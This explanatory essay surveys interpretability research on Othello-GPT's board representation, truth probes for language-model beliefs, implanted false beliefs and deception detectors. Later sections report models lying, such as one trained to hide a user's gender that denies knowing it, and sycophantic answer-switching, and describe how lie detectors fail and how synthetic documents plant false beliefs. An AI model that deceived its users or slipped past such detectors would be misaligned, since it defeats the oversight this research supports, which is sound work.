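Nobody can list everything in a chatbot's training text or say exactly which state inside it would count as knowing the capital of Australia. Both tasks are easier for a network trained on a board game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, only on lists of Othello moves. They then searched its activations for a representation of the board.

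Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, and a list of moves doesn't record its current colour.

The network, called Othello-GPT, received each game as a list of squares, such as C5 followed by C4, and had to predict the next square. Li and colleagues never gave it the rules or a picture of the board, and never told it that C4 is beside C5. One version learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another from a much smaller set of championship games.

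### What legal moves can show

On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. It can't have done this by memorising whole games, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, a quarter of the tree of possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

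But the network could have picked up regularities in the lists that have little to do with who holds which square. Corners, for example, are never legal in the first few moves and often legal near the end, so counting moves would help it predict legal ones. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, gave a more extreme example, a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, yet it stores no information about the board. Guessing works far less well in Othello, as the untrained network's failures show, but a low error rate still doesn't reveal how the trained network finds legal moves.

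### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer, which can compute more complicated functions, got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the worry that a probe this powerful might compute the board itself rather than read it from the network. Li and colleagues partly answered this by training the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose activations also preserve some information about the moves. That probe got about 26% of squares wrong, so training had made the board much easier to read from the activations. But the network's predictions might still not have depended on this board information,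 and the researchers had to change it to find out.

The researchers paused the network partway through its computation, adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and did the same at each remaining layer. Then they looked at which moves the network predicted.

A single move is enough to show what the test involves. Letters give the row and numbers the column. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5, so it turns black. Suppose someone then edits the activations so that the probe reads D5 as white again.

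| | Black discs | White discs | Legal replies for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual board | C5, D4, D5, E5 | E4 | C4, C6, E6 |
| Edited board | C5, D4, E5 | D5, E4 | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

C6 was legal because it would have trapped the black disc on D5 against E4. With D5 white, C6 traps nothing, while B5, D3 and F5 become legal because each now traps a black disc against D5. The list of moves still contains only C5. If the network's predictions come directly from regularities in such lists, it should still predict C6. If they depend on the encoded board, it should drop C6 and add the three new squares. The network could not have learned what to predict here from any game, since Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white.

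Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. For each edit, they took as many of the network's top predictions as the edited board had legal moves, then counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones. If the predictions had not responded to the edits, the averages would have been 2.68 and 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network uses the encoded board, as Millière and Buckner's use condition requires.

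### "Mine" and "yours"

Because linear probes had done so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had done badly because of how the squares were labelled. They trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player who moves next. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

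The network has to predict moves for both sides, and the rules are the same for both. An activation pattern that marks the discs of the player to move will mark black discs on Black's turns and white discs on White's. A linear probe for "black" can't follow this pattern because it can't reverse its answer every other move. Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" also made editing the board much simpler. Nanda and colleagues pushed a square towards "mine" or "yours" by adding a single vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations at each layer. This averaged 0.10 errors, about as good as the earlier, more laborious method.

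They took this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are the obvious categories to anyone who has seen an Othello set, but Othello-GPT has only received lists of moves. Anyone who stopped at the first linear probes might have concluded that the network had no usable record of the board.

The lesson also affects whether we should say the network knows that E4 is white or that E4 belongs to the opponent. Interventions can't easily settle this, because given whose turn it is, each fact implies the other, so both kinds of edit should produce the same new moves. The second description is simpler, but simplicity depends partly on the observer. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. It could be described as a complicated representation of distance or as a simple representation of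 distance squared, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity.

They also found that the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the thirtieth move, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did, even when only 90% of the squares had to be right. Late in a game most empty squares are likely to be legal anyway, so the network may be able to find legal moves with less computation. Yet editing the board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average against 1.988 without an edit. The network seems to combine more than one way of finding legal moves.

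### A bag of local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for a procedure by which the network works out the board and found many small rules tied to particular squares. One rule, in the first two layers, marks B4, C4 and D4 as a player's if that player has just placed a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often right, since a disc on A4 that traps B4 and C4 needs another of that player's discs on D4. But the rule doesn't depend on which player held B4 and C4, so it sometimes marks a square wrongly, and later layers correct the mistake. Other neurons, the network's single units, respond to particular patterns of discs that make a move legal. "Clock neurons" respond mainly to the number of moves played. Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network has only a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule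 out that it also has a compact algorithm.

Commenters on the post doubted that the contrast was so sharp. An ordinary program for checking Othello moves would also look like a mass of separate local checks if a machine ran them all at once. The obvious method of updating the board one move at a time needs up to 60 sequential steps, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. One commenter suggested that a better test would be whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. If it could, the bag of rules would be an algorithm carried out in parallel.

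In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then switched off the neurons that the trees had linked to one board pattern that makes a particular move legal. The probability the network gave that move fell nearly twice as much in positions where that pattern made it legal as in positions where a different pattern did. The neurons that the trees didn't predict well may take part in computations that don't follow compact rules.

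In Singh and colleagues' account, the early layers build up a record of the board, and the rule-like neurons in layers 5 and 6 compute legal moves from it. A network can therefore use local rules and also represent the board. The record may also be less piecemeal than the rules. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) treats square and colour as separate concepts and finds structure shared by the encodings of different squares.

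The local-rules objection is stronger against the claim that Othello-GPT knows the rules of Othello than against the claim that it knows the board. A person who understands trapping can apply it anywhere on the board, or on a larger board. Othello-GPT has separate neurons for the same pattern in different places, and may have nothing that represents trapping in general.

### Testing for a world model from outside

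Researchers often discuss these results in terms of a "world model". *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses a working definition of a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. By that definition, accurate probes nearly establish that Othello-GPT has one. Keyon Vafa's group sets a stricter standard, and its tests don't require access to activations.

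The 2024 tests rely on the fact that different lists of moves can lead to the same board. A network that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both lists. If two lists lead to different boards, it should allow some continuations after one but not the other. Comparing whole continuations matters because two different boards may have the same legal moves now and different ones only several turns later.

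MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* reports that only one network showed a coherent model of Othello. According to the summary in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), the network trained on random games treated different move sequences that led to the same board as the same state, and the one trained on championship games did not. The championship network predicted a next move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. Vafa suggested that random players show a network the full range of moves, including bad ones that champions would never play.

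Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were possible, and probes suggested that the networks' internal states encoded the taxi's location. But the street map they reconstructed from the networks' outputs included nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations, and the networks' route planning broke down when they introduced detours. So a probe can succeed even when the network's map is badly incoherent. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) repeats the warning about probes and tests networks with adversarial sequences instead.

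### Orbits, and what carries over to a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network can use what it has learned for something new. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next, which it did almost perfectly. Then they trained it further, on a small number of examples, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers and got nonsense, such as the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law.

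Researchers labelled each possible Othello board 0 or 1 at random, trained networks further on a few labelled games, and checked the labels the networks gave to other games. Two games that reach the same board should get the same label. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.703 and an untrained transformer scored 0.708. On a second measure, whether different boards get different labels, the trained transformer scored 0.624 and the untrained one 0.843. Learning to predict Othello moves therefore gave the transformer no advantage on either measure.

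The networks seem to have carried over something closer to the set of legal moves. They tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network further to predict the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

This is more consistent with the accurate probes than it first seems. If errors were independent, a probe that is right about 99.6% of squares would still get at least one of the 64 wrong on nearly a quarter of boards. The two methods also test different things. Nanda and colleagues showed that the network uses its record of the board to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues showed that this record is hard to use for other purposes.

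The conclusion about orbits depends more on the set-up. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2025 network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it learned this poorly. They instead gave transformers plain numbers and varied how many past positions each could use. When a network could use only the last two positions, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly. When it could use 100, the probe recovered the force less well but the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly. Kepler had described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with forces. The networks with the longer history also predicted better.

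Anyone who probes only for Newton's forces could easily miss a network that uses Kepler's ellipses, just as researchers who probed for black and white missed "mine" and "yours". Liu and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks when they write that the network "knows" force, because it doesn't output Newton's equations. It seems more important that they relied on probes to identify the two models and did not edit the encoded force to see whether the predicted orbit would change. They therefore showed that the information was present, but not that the network used it.

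### Other networks

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. With the full set of random games, every model made errors less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to generate two moves in a row, error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. They also found that a simple mapping could bring the activations of one model close to those of another, with similarity scores as high as 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes provided.

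The low error rates show that the result isn't peculiar to one small network. The similarity scores are less persuasive, because networks can resemble one another by sharing a shortcut. The models in that comparison had also learned from only 20,000 games. On random games, models trained on so few still made illegal predictions about 27% to 38% of the time, so the high similarity can't mean that they had mastered the board. Yuan and Søgaard made no interventions that could settle the question.

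Cao and colleagues returned to the original network in November 2026 and looked for traces of broken rules in its activations. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and could also separate three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs and moving out of turn. A cruder measure, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next, ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They leave to later work whether these traces affect what the network does. They also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58, although its top prediction is hardly ever illegal.

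### What "it knows the board" claims

On the behavioural reading, whether Othello-GPT knows the board depends on the range of situations considered. Both versions do well at making legal moves in ordinary games. When the range includes unusual moves and different routes to the same board, the version trained on random games still does well, but the version trained on championship games does not. On new tasks that depend on the board, even transformers trained on random games do badly.

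The case for saying that the network trained on random games knows the board is stronger on the internal-representation reading. A state inside the network carries information about each square, and editing that state changes the predicted moves to fit the edited board, even when no game could reach that board. That is enough to say that the network represents the board and uses the representation, at least when predicting moves. A stricter version of the reading, closer to Fodor's, would require a state that can combine with many different goals, and the evidence that the network has such a state is poor.

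The sceptical results come mostly from tests of the network's behaviour, and the favourable ones from studies of its internals. This is a little surprising, because people often assume that behaviour is the easier test to pass.

A network that gets the right answer from local rules is usually not right by accident. Training kept these rules because they led to legal predictions, and when one gives a wrong result, others tend to correct it. The interventions also show that the predicted moves would have changed appropriately if the encoded board had been different, so the network isn't like someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. An individual prediction can still be lucky, for instance if two rules give wrong results and their errors cancel out. But when an encoded board has errors and still gives all the right legal moves, that need not be luck, because the network may be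 reliable about the squares that affect legality and unreliable about the rest.

The random player in the Connect-4 example relies more completely on luck, because nothing in it depends on which columns are full. The championship network is in between. It is fairly reliable in games like those it learned from, but a few odd, legal moves are enough to make it fail, so some of its success depends on opponents playing as champions do.

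## Does a truth probe show what a language model believes?

A truth probe is meant to read from a language model's activations whether the model takes a sentence to be true, even if its output suggests otherwise. A reliable one would show whether the chatbot was treating "Canberra" as the right answer when it printed "Sydney". Researchers who probed Othello-GPT could check every reading against the real board by replaying the moves, but nobody can check a language model's beliefs this way.

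Researchers train one in the same way as a probe for grammatical number, but on simple sentences whose truth nobody disputes. Some are true, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and some are false. The activations usually come from the final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence, and a linear probe takes a weighted sum of them. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write its estimate of the probability that a sentence is true as

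P(true) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*w*·*h*</sup>)

where *h* is the list of activations, minus their average over the training sentences, and *w* is the list of weights. Training adjusts *w* until true sentences score near 1 and false ones near 0. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, the "truth direction", and sentences further along it get higher scores.

A truth probe receives the model's internal activations, not the sentence that produced them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares the probe's task to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about.

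### Four standards

A probe that correctly sorts new sentences as true or false shows only that the model's activations differ between the two. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for calling the state behind that difference belief-like. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, such as the locations of large cities. Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with each other. If the probe rates "Paris is in France" as true, it should rate "Paris is not in France" as false, and paraphrasing a sentence shouldn't change its rating. Uniformity requires the same method to work across subjects, from cities to the sizes of numbers.

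Use, much like Millière and Buckner's use condition, requires the model to rely on the state when it works out what to write. In one of their examples, someone going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers pushed the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model started to recommend the newspaper, that would be evidence that it had been using the belief.

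Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require any internal representation of truth. They look for one in language models for practical reasons. An economist can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may not want them. Researchers can, however, read and change all of a model's activations.

### The trouble with "not"

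In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, with no scare quotes around "Knows". Their probe, a small neural network, scored well, but none of its test sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. This happened even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

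So the probe had learned something that coincided with truth only on the original sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein expect this problem to recur, because most Westerners also tend to believe undisputed truths, and anyone can usually check them online. Training for coherence alone doesn't solve the problem. Collin Burns and colleagues had trained probes without labels, mainly by requiring a sentence and its negation to get opposite ratings. That requirement makes sense even for claims nobody can check, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. But a probe could satisfy it about as well by tracking what most Westerners believe as by tracking what is true.

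In 2024 Bürger and colleagues explained the failure on negated sentences by proposing two directions. Along a general truth direction, true sentences are always on one side and false ones on the other. Along a polarity-sensitive direction, the sides swap when the sentence contains "not". In a simplified version with made-up values:

| Sentence | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|
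| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 |

A probe trained only on sentences without "not" cannot distinguish the two directions. If it gives the polarity-sensitive one three times as much weight as the other, "Paris is not in Japan" scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the probe classifies this true sentence as false.

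Bürger and colleagues had studied only layer 12. Poulis and colleagues probed all 32 layers of a Llama model and found that the balance between the two directions shifts from layer to layer. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and after that the general direction accounted for the larger share. A probe trained on plain sentences got negated ones almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10, but did well on them in later layers. The two directions therefore look like a stage in the model's processing, and a probe's failure at one layer doesn't show that the model has no coherent record of truth at another.

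For sentences that require the model to count, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", a truth direction appeared only in late layers. Telling the model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the direction and could help the probe to generalise. Perhaps the model doesn't always work out whether a sentence is true unless something prompts it to. In Chalmers's terms, some of its beliefs would then be dispositional, and a probe for occurrent beliefs would miss them.

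### One truth direction or many

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark made a stronger case for a truth direction in 2023, using language models with 13 and 70 billion weights. Probes trained on statements about cities, with and without "not", also worked on negated statements about Spanish words and their English translations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording alone could explain this transfer. A classifier that used only short sequences of words got 50% right, while the original probes got 96% and 99%. Probes trained on "larger than" statements did much worse on "smaller than" statements, getting only 7% right in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. The wording classifier got all of these statements wrong, so the smaller model's probe may have relied on similar cues.

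Marks and Tegmark also tested whether a model uses the truth direction. They asked the model whether a statement was true, shifted the model's activations along the direction, and found that its answer tended to change as expected. This is good evidence that the direction matters when the model judges whether a statement is true, but weaker evidence that the model uses the same direction in other tasks, such as recommending an umbrella.

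In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a wider range of subjects in a 70-billion-weight Llama model: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics and fiction (such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random true sentence above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and transferred well to the other four.

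The probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and maths questions, then repeated them with a note from a user who claimed relevant expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and preferred another answer. If the model switched to that answer, they counted it as a lie. But some of these switches may have been sincere, as when a student defers to a mathematician and really changes their mind. A probe for belief should not classify a sincere switch as a lie.

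A probe trained on all the kinds of example at once did well on every one, so a general truth direction seems to exist. But when Ying and colleagues pushed the model's activations along it, the model became slightly worse at choosing correct answers, whereas pushing along a direction specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers. The general direction therefore does best on uniformity but badly on use, and the specific directions do the reverse. Herrmann and Levinstein had allowed for something like this, where a model tracks truth piecemeal and so in some sense has beliefs, but has no single state for a probe to find.

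Good transfer also depends on the probe's training data. If the model always answers honestly in that data, the true answer is always the one the model is about to give. The probe may then learn to detect the model's upcoming answer instead of the truth, and give reversed results when the model lies. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained only on honest contexts scored near 0 when the model lied about a secret bit, while probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. The paper describes this as a result about what researchers can decode, "not about belief or use".

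### Facts a model encodes but does not state

Probes have sometimes picked out correct answers that a model almost never gives. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) pair each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one. They define a model's knowledge of the fact as *K*, the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can be external, such as the probability that the model would write the answer, or that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also be internal, which here means the output of a linear probe. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher *K* than any external one.

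They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

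One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and never wrote "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of the two correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The probe ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in all eight, while the probability of writing each answer did so in three.

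Gekhman and colleagues call this perfect knowledge, but the probe's scores were 0.47 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.08 for "Volvo". If we read those scores as probabilities, the probe rated both correct answers as more likely wrong than right. Ranking the right answer first doesn't require believing it. In this example, a probe could also succeed by relying on the fact that a manufacturer's name often appears in the product's name, though that wouldn't help with questions about spouses or authors.

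The probe criterion in DeepMind's definition would presumably count such a fact as something the model "knows". The fact doesn't meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, since the information apparently had little effect on what the model wrote. On the behavioural reading, the models can still have some of the knowledge, because they were much better at recognising correct answers than at producing them, like people with a name on the tip of their tongue. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 sampled raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and to 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer wherever it was missing.

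Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, since it then probably knew the answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) likewise defines a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and discards questions where that answer is wrong. These precautions are sensible, but on the remaining questions, what the model believes is also what is true. To find out which of the two a probe detects, researchers need a model that they already know has a false belief.

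### Implanted beliefs

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tried to create such models by giving a 70-billion-weight Llama model 24 false beliefs, usually one at a time. Some were plausible, such as that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Others were egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

The researchers compared three methods: arguing persuasively for the claim in the model's standing instructions, editing its weights directly, and training it on 40,000 invented documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then measured "belief depth" by whether the model applied the claim in other tasks, whether it kept to the claim under scrutiny, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for genuine knowledge.

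One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. If a model believed this, it should use 450°F when writing software for a smart oven, and should account for the heat when estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. The researchers also told the model that its training had included something false, and had another model argue with it over four turns. Direct editing did badly throughout. Models given persuasive instructions applied the claims in other tasks but often abandoned them under pressure. Models trained on documents usually kept to the claims, except for the most egregious. One such model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

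An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. This is useful evidence that such probes track what the model is treating as true, not just the labels people would give. But the probe did not distinguish firm beliefs from temporary ones, since it gave similar readings for claims that were only in the instructions, many of which the model dropped when challenged.

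Slocum and colleagues then gave an 8-billion-weight model 20 false and 20 true claims and trained probes to find any direction that separated falsehoods from truths. They tested each probe on a claim left out of its training. The probes caught most of the false claims implanted with documents, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about recent events before that cutoff. The researchers point out that even if a probe can tell an implanted claim from ordinary knowledge, this doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim. The invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than normal web text, and the probes may have detected traces of that difference.

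### Believing and accepting

A claim that a model relies on in one task and gives up in the next may not be a belief. Philosophers use "acceptance" for treating a claim as settled for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer can accept a client's innocence during a trial while privately doubting it. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that current probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. Like a belief, an accepted claim can influence what a model writes, appear across many subjects and cohere with other claims, so a state might do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's standards without being a belief.

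Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, Friedman and Duede distinguish belief from acceptance by how each varies. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. Researchers could therefore raise the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, or change the evidence while keeping the stakes fixed, and see whether the model still relies on the claim. Friedman and Duede recommend starting with behaviour, and borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that somebody who studied only an ostrich feather would never discover flight. They would have researchers observe the model across many kinds of conversation, varying its training and instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. Only then would researchers know which differences to look for inside the model.

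In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein give more weight to models' internals. They say there is much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but researchers have perfect access to the models' internals. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world. They think beliefs and desires would also require pursuing goals, and they leave open whether the models' behaviour is stable enough to count as that.

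Unstable behaviour is a problem for Friedman and Duede's proposal. If a model contradicts itself whenever the context changes, testing it in more contexts may only produce more contradictions. They might reply that a model could have different beliefs in different contexts, and that researchers would discover this only by observing it in many of them. Perfect access also helps less than it sounds, because someone can read every activation without knowing what any of them means.

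The evidence on implanted beliefs supports Friedman and Duede's view of the order in which the work should be done. The ordinary truth probe missed the difference between claims in documents and claims in instructions, while challenging the models revealed it. But their claim about what probes can't do applies to current techniques, and newer ones are getting closer to testing what a model believes.

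In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to make a model treat any claim in a special part of its prompt as something it knows, and not merely play along. They trained it on invented documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in the prompt for each document. On simple questions about new false claims, the model relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt 86% of the time, up from 9% before training. They say that by "believes" they mean the model behaves as if it believes the claim.

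Sutradhar and Roger also examined the models' activations, using a method that translates them into the words they point towards. When the original model had a false claim in its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in its middle layers. In the trained model, these words appeared no more for a false claim than for a true one. This counts against the idea that the trained model goes along with claims it registers as false, but it doesn't rule out that the model accepts them without any opinion either way. The trained model also gave up claims under pressure more often than models trained on documents about a single claim. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which, as they acknowledge, made its silence about the prompt weaker evidence of belief.

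### When is a false statement a lie?

Safety researchers want truth probes mostly to catch models that deceive people on purpose. To test a deception detector, they need examples already labelled as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack these examples, because whether an example is deceptive depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

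Researchers can attribute beliefs by taking Dennett's intentional stance. Beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so someone who knows two of the three can often infer the third. With an animal, hunger or fear is usually a fair guess at the desire. With a chatbot, both the belief and the desire are uncertain. Its only actions may be statements, and when two statements conflict, it isn't obvious which one shows the belief. An agent that writes and runs software gives researchers more evidence, because what it does can contradict what it says.

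In one test of honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and knows about a security breach. The president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and described its own ramrod posture and steady voice. The test would count this as dishonest, but the answer reads like someone writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts from this test, it very often suggested an AI researcher.

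In another experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. It was very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity, although it readily dropped the roles in the honesty test when told to stop role-playing. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but honest. The same doubt arises about the model that defers to a mathematician.

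Training a model to lie doesn't settle the question either. Suppose researchers train one to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. It may know the right answers and be trying to mislead her, or it may just give wrong answers automatically when her name appears. It might even have learned that the name changes which answer is right.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) has a narrower target, the knowing falsehood, which is a statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Researchers therefore don't have to identify a goal, but they still have to establish the belief, which the paper says is difficult in general. It accepts evidence from the conversation itself, for example, or from beliefs that training has instilled.

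Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to make sure that their models held a belief before testing any detectors. They trained models to keep secrets, such as the belief that the user is a woman. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, one of these models used the feminine form "allée", and its chain of thought gave the user's gender as the reason. Asked directly whether it knew the user's gender, it wrote in its chain of thought that it did, then denied it in its answer. This is about as clear a case of lying as anyone has produced, because the model used the belief to translate and denied it when asked.

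Three detectors that used activations or answer probabilities did well when researchers had simply instructed models to lie. Their typical scores, which averaged accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, were between 0.81 and 0.85, where guessing would get 0.5. On the models trained to keep secrets, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Two of the three detectors also did badly when the original models kept the gender secret because they were instructed to, so training was not the only cause.

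Another AI model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies for which the chain of thought showed the lying model's belief. They describe a circularity in all such tests, which is that anyone who verifies that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected the lie by some other means. The tests therefore exclude lies that nobody can yet detect.

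They think probes may still be useful as one of several tools for auditing a model. A score of 0.65 can suggest where to look more closely, but it can't support a confident claim that a model has no hidden goal.

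## Does explaining a hallucination require the word "knows"?

When a chatbot invents an answer, researchers call it a hallucination. The chatbot need not be lying, because it may have no correct answer to hide, but the puzzle is why it answers instead of admitting ignorance. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced part of the cause inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and labelled the relevant parts of the network "known answer" and "can't answer". The explanation may depend on those labels, or they may only help people follow it.

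The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. The Anthropic researchers first broke Haiku's activations into "features", patterns that each respond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a kind of name. They labelled each feature mainly by looking at the texts that activate it. Then they graphed which features strengthened or weakened which others as Haiku produced one word of output.

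Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, who developed the method, build such a graph by replacing part of the network with a more interpretable component trained to approximate it, then tracing causes through the modified network. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original network, which researchers test by intervening in the original.

### A default apology

Without chat formatting, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It has no facts about anyone of that name, so any sport would be a guess. When a user asks which sport Batkin plays, the chat version outputs an apology and a statement that it can't find a record of him. When the user asks the same question about Michael Jordan, it outputs "Basketball".

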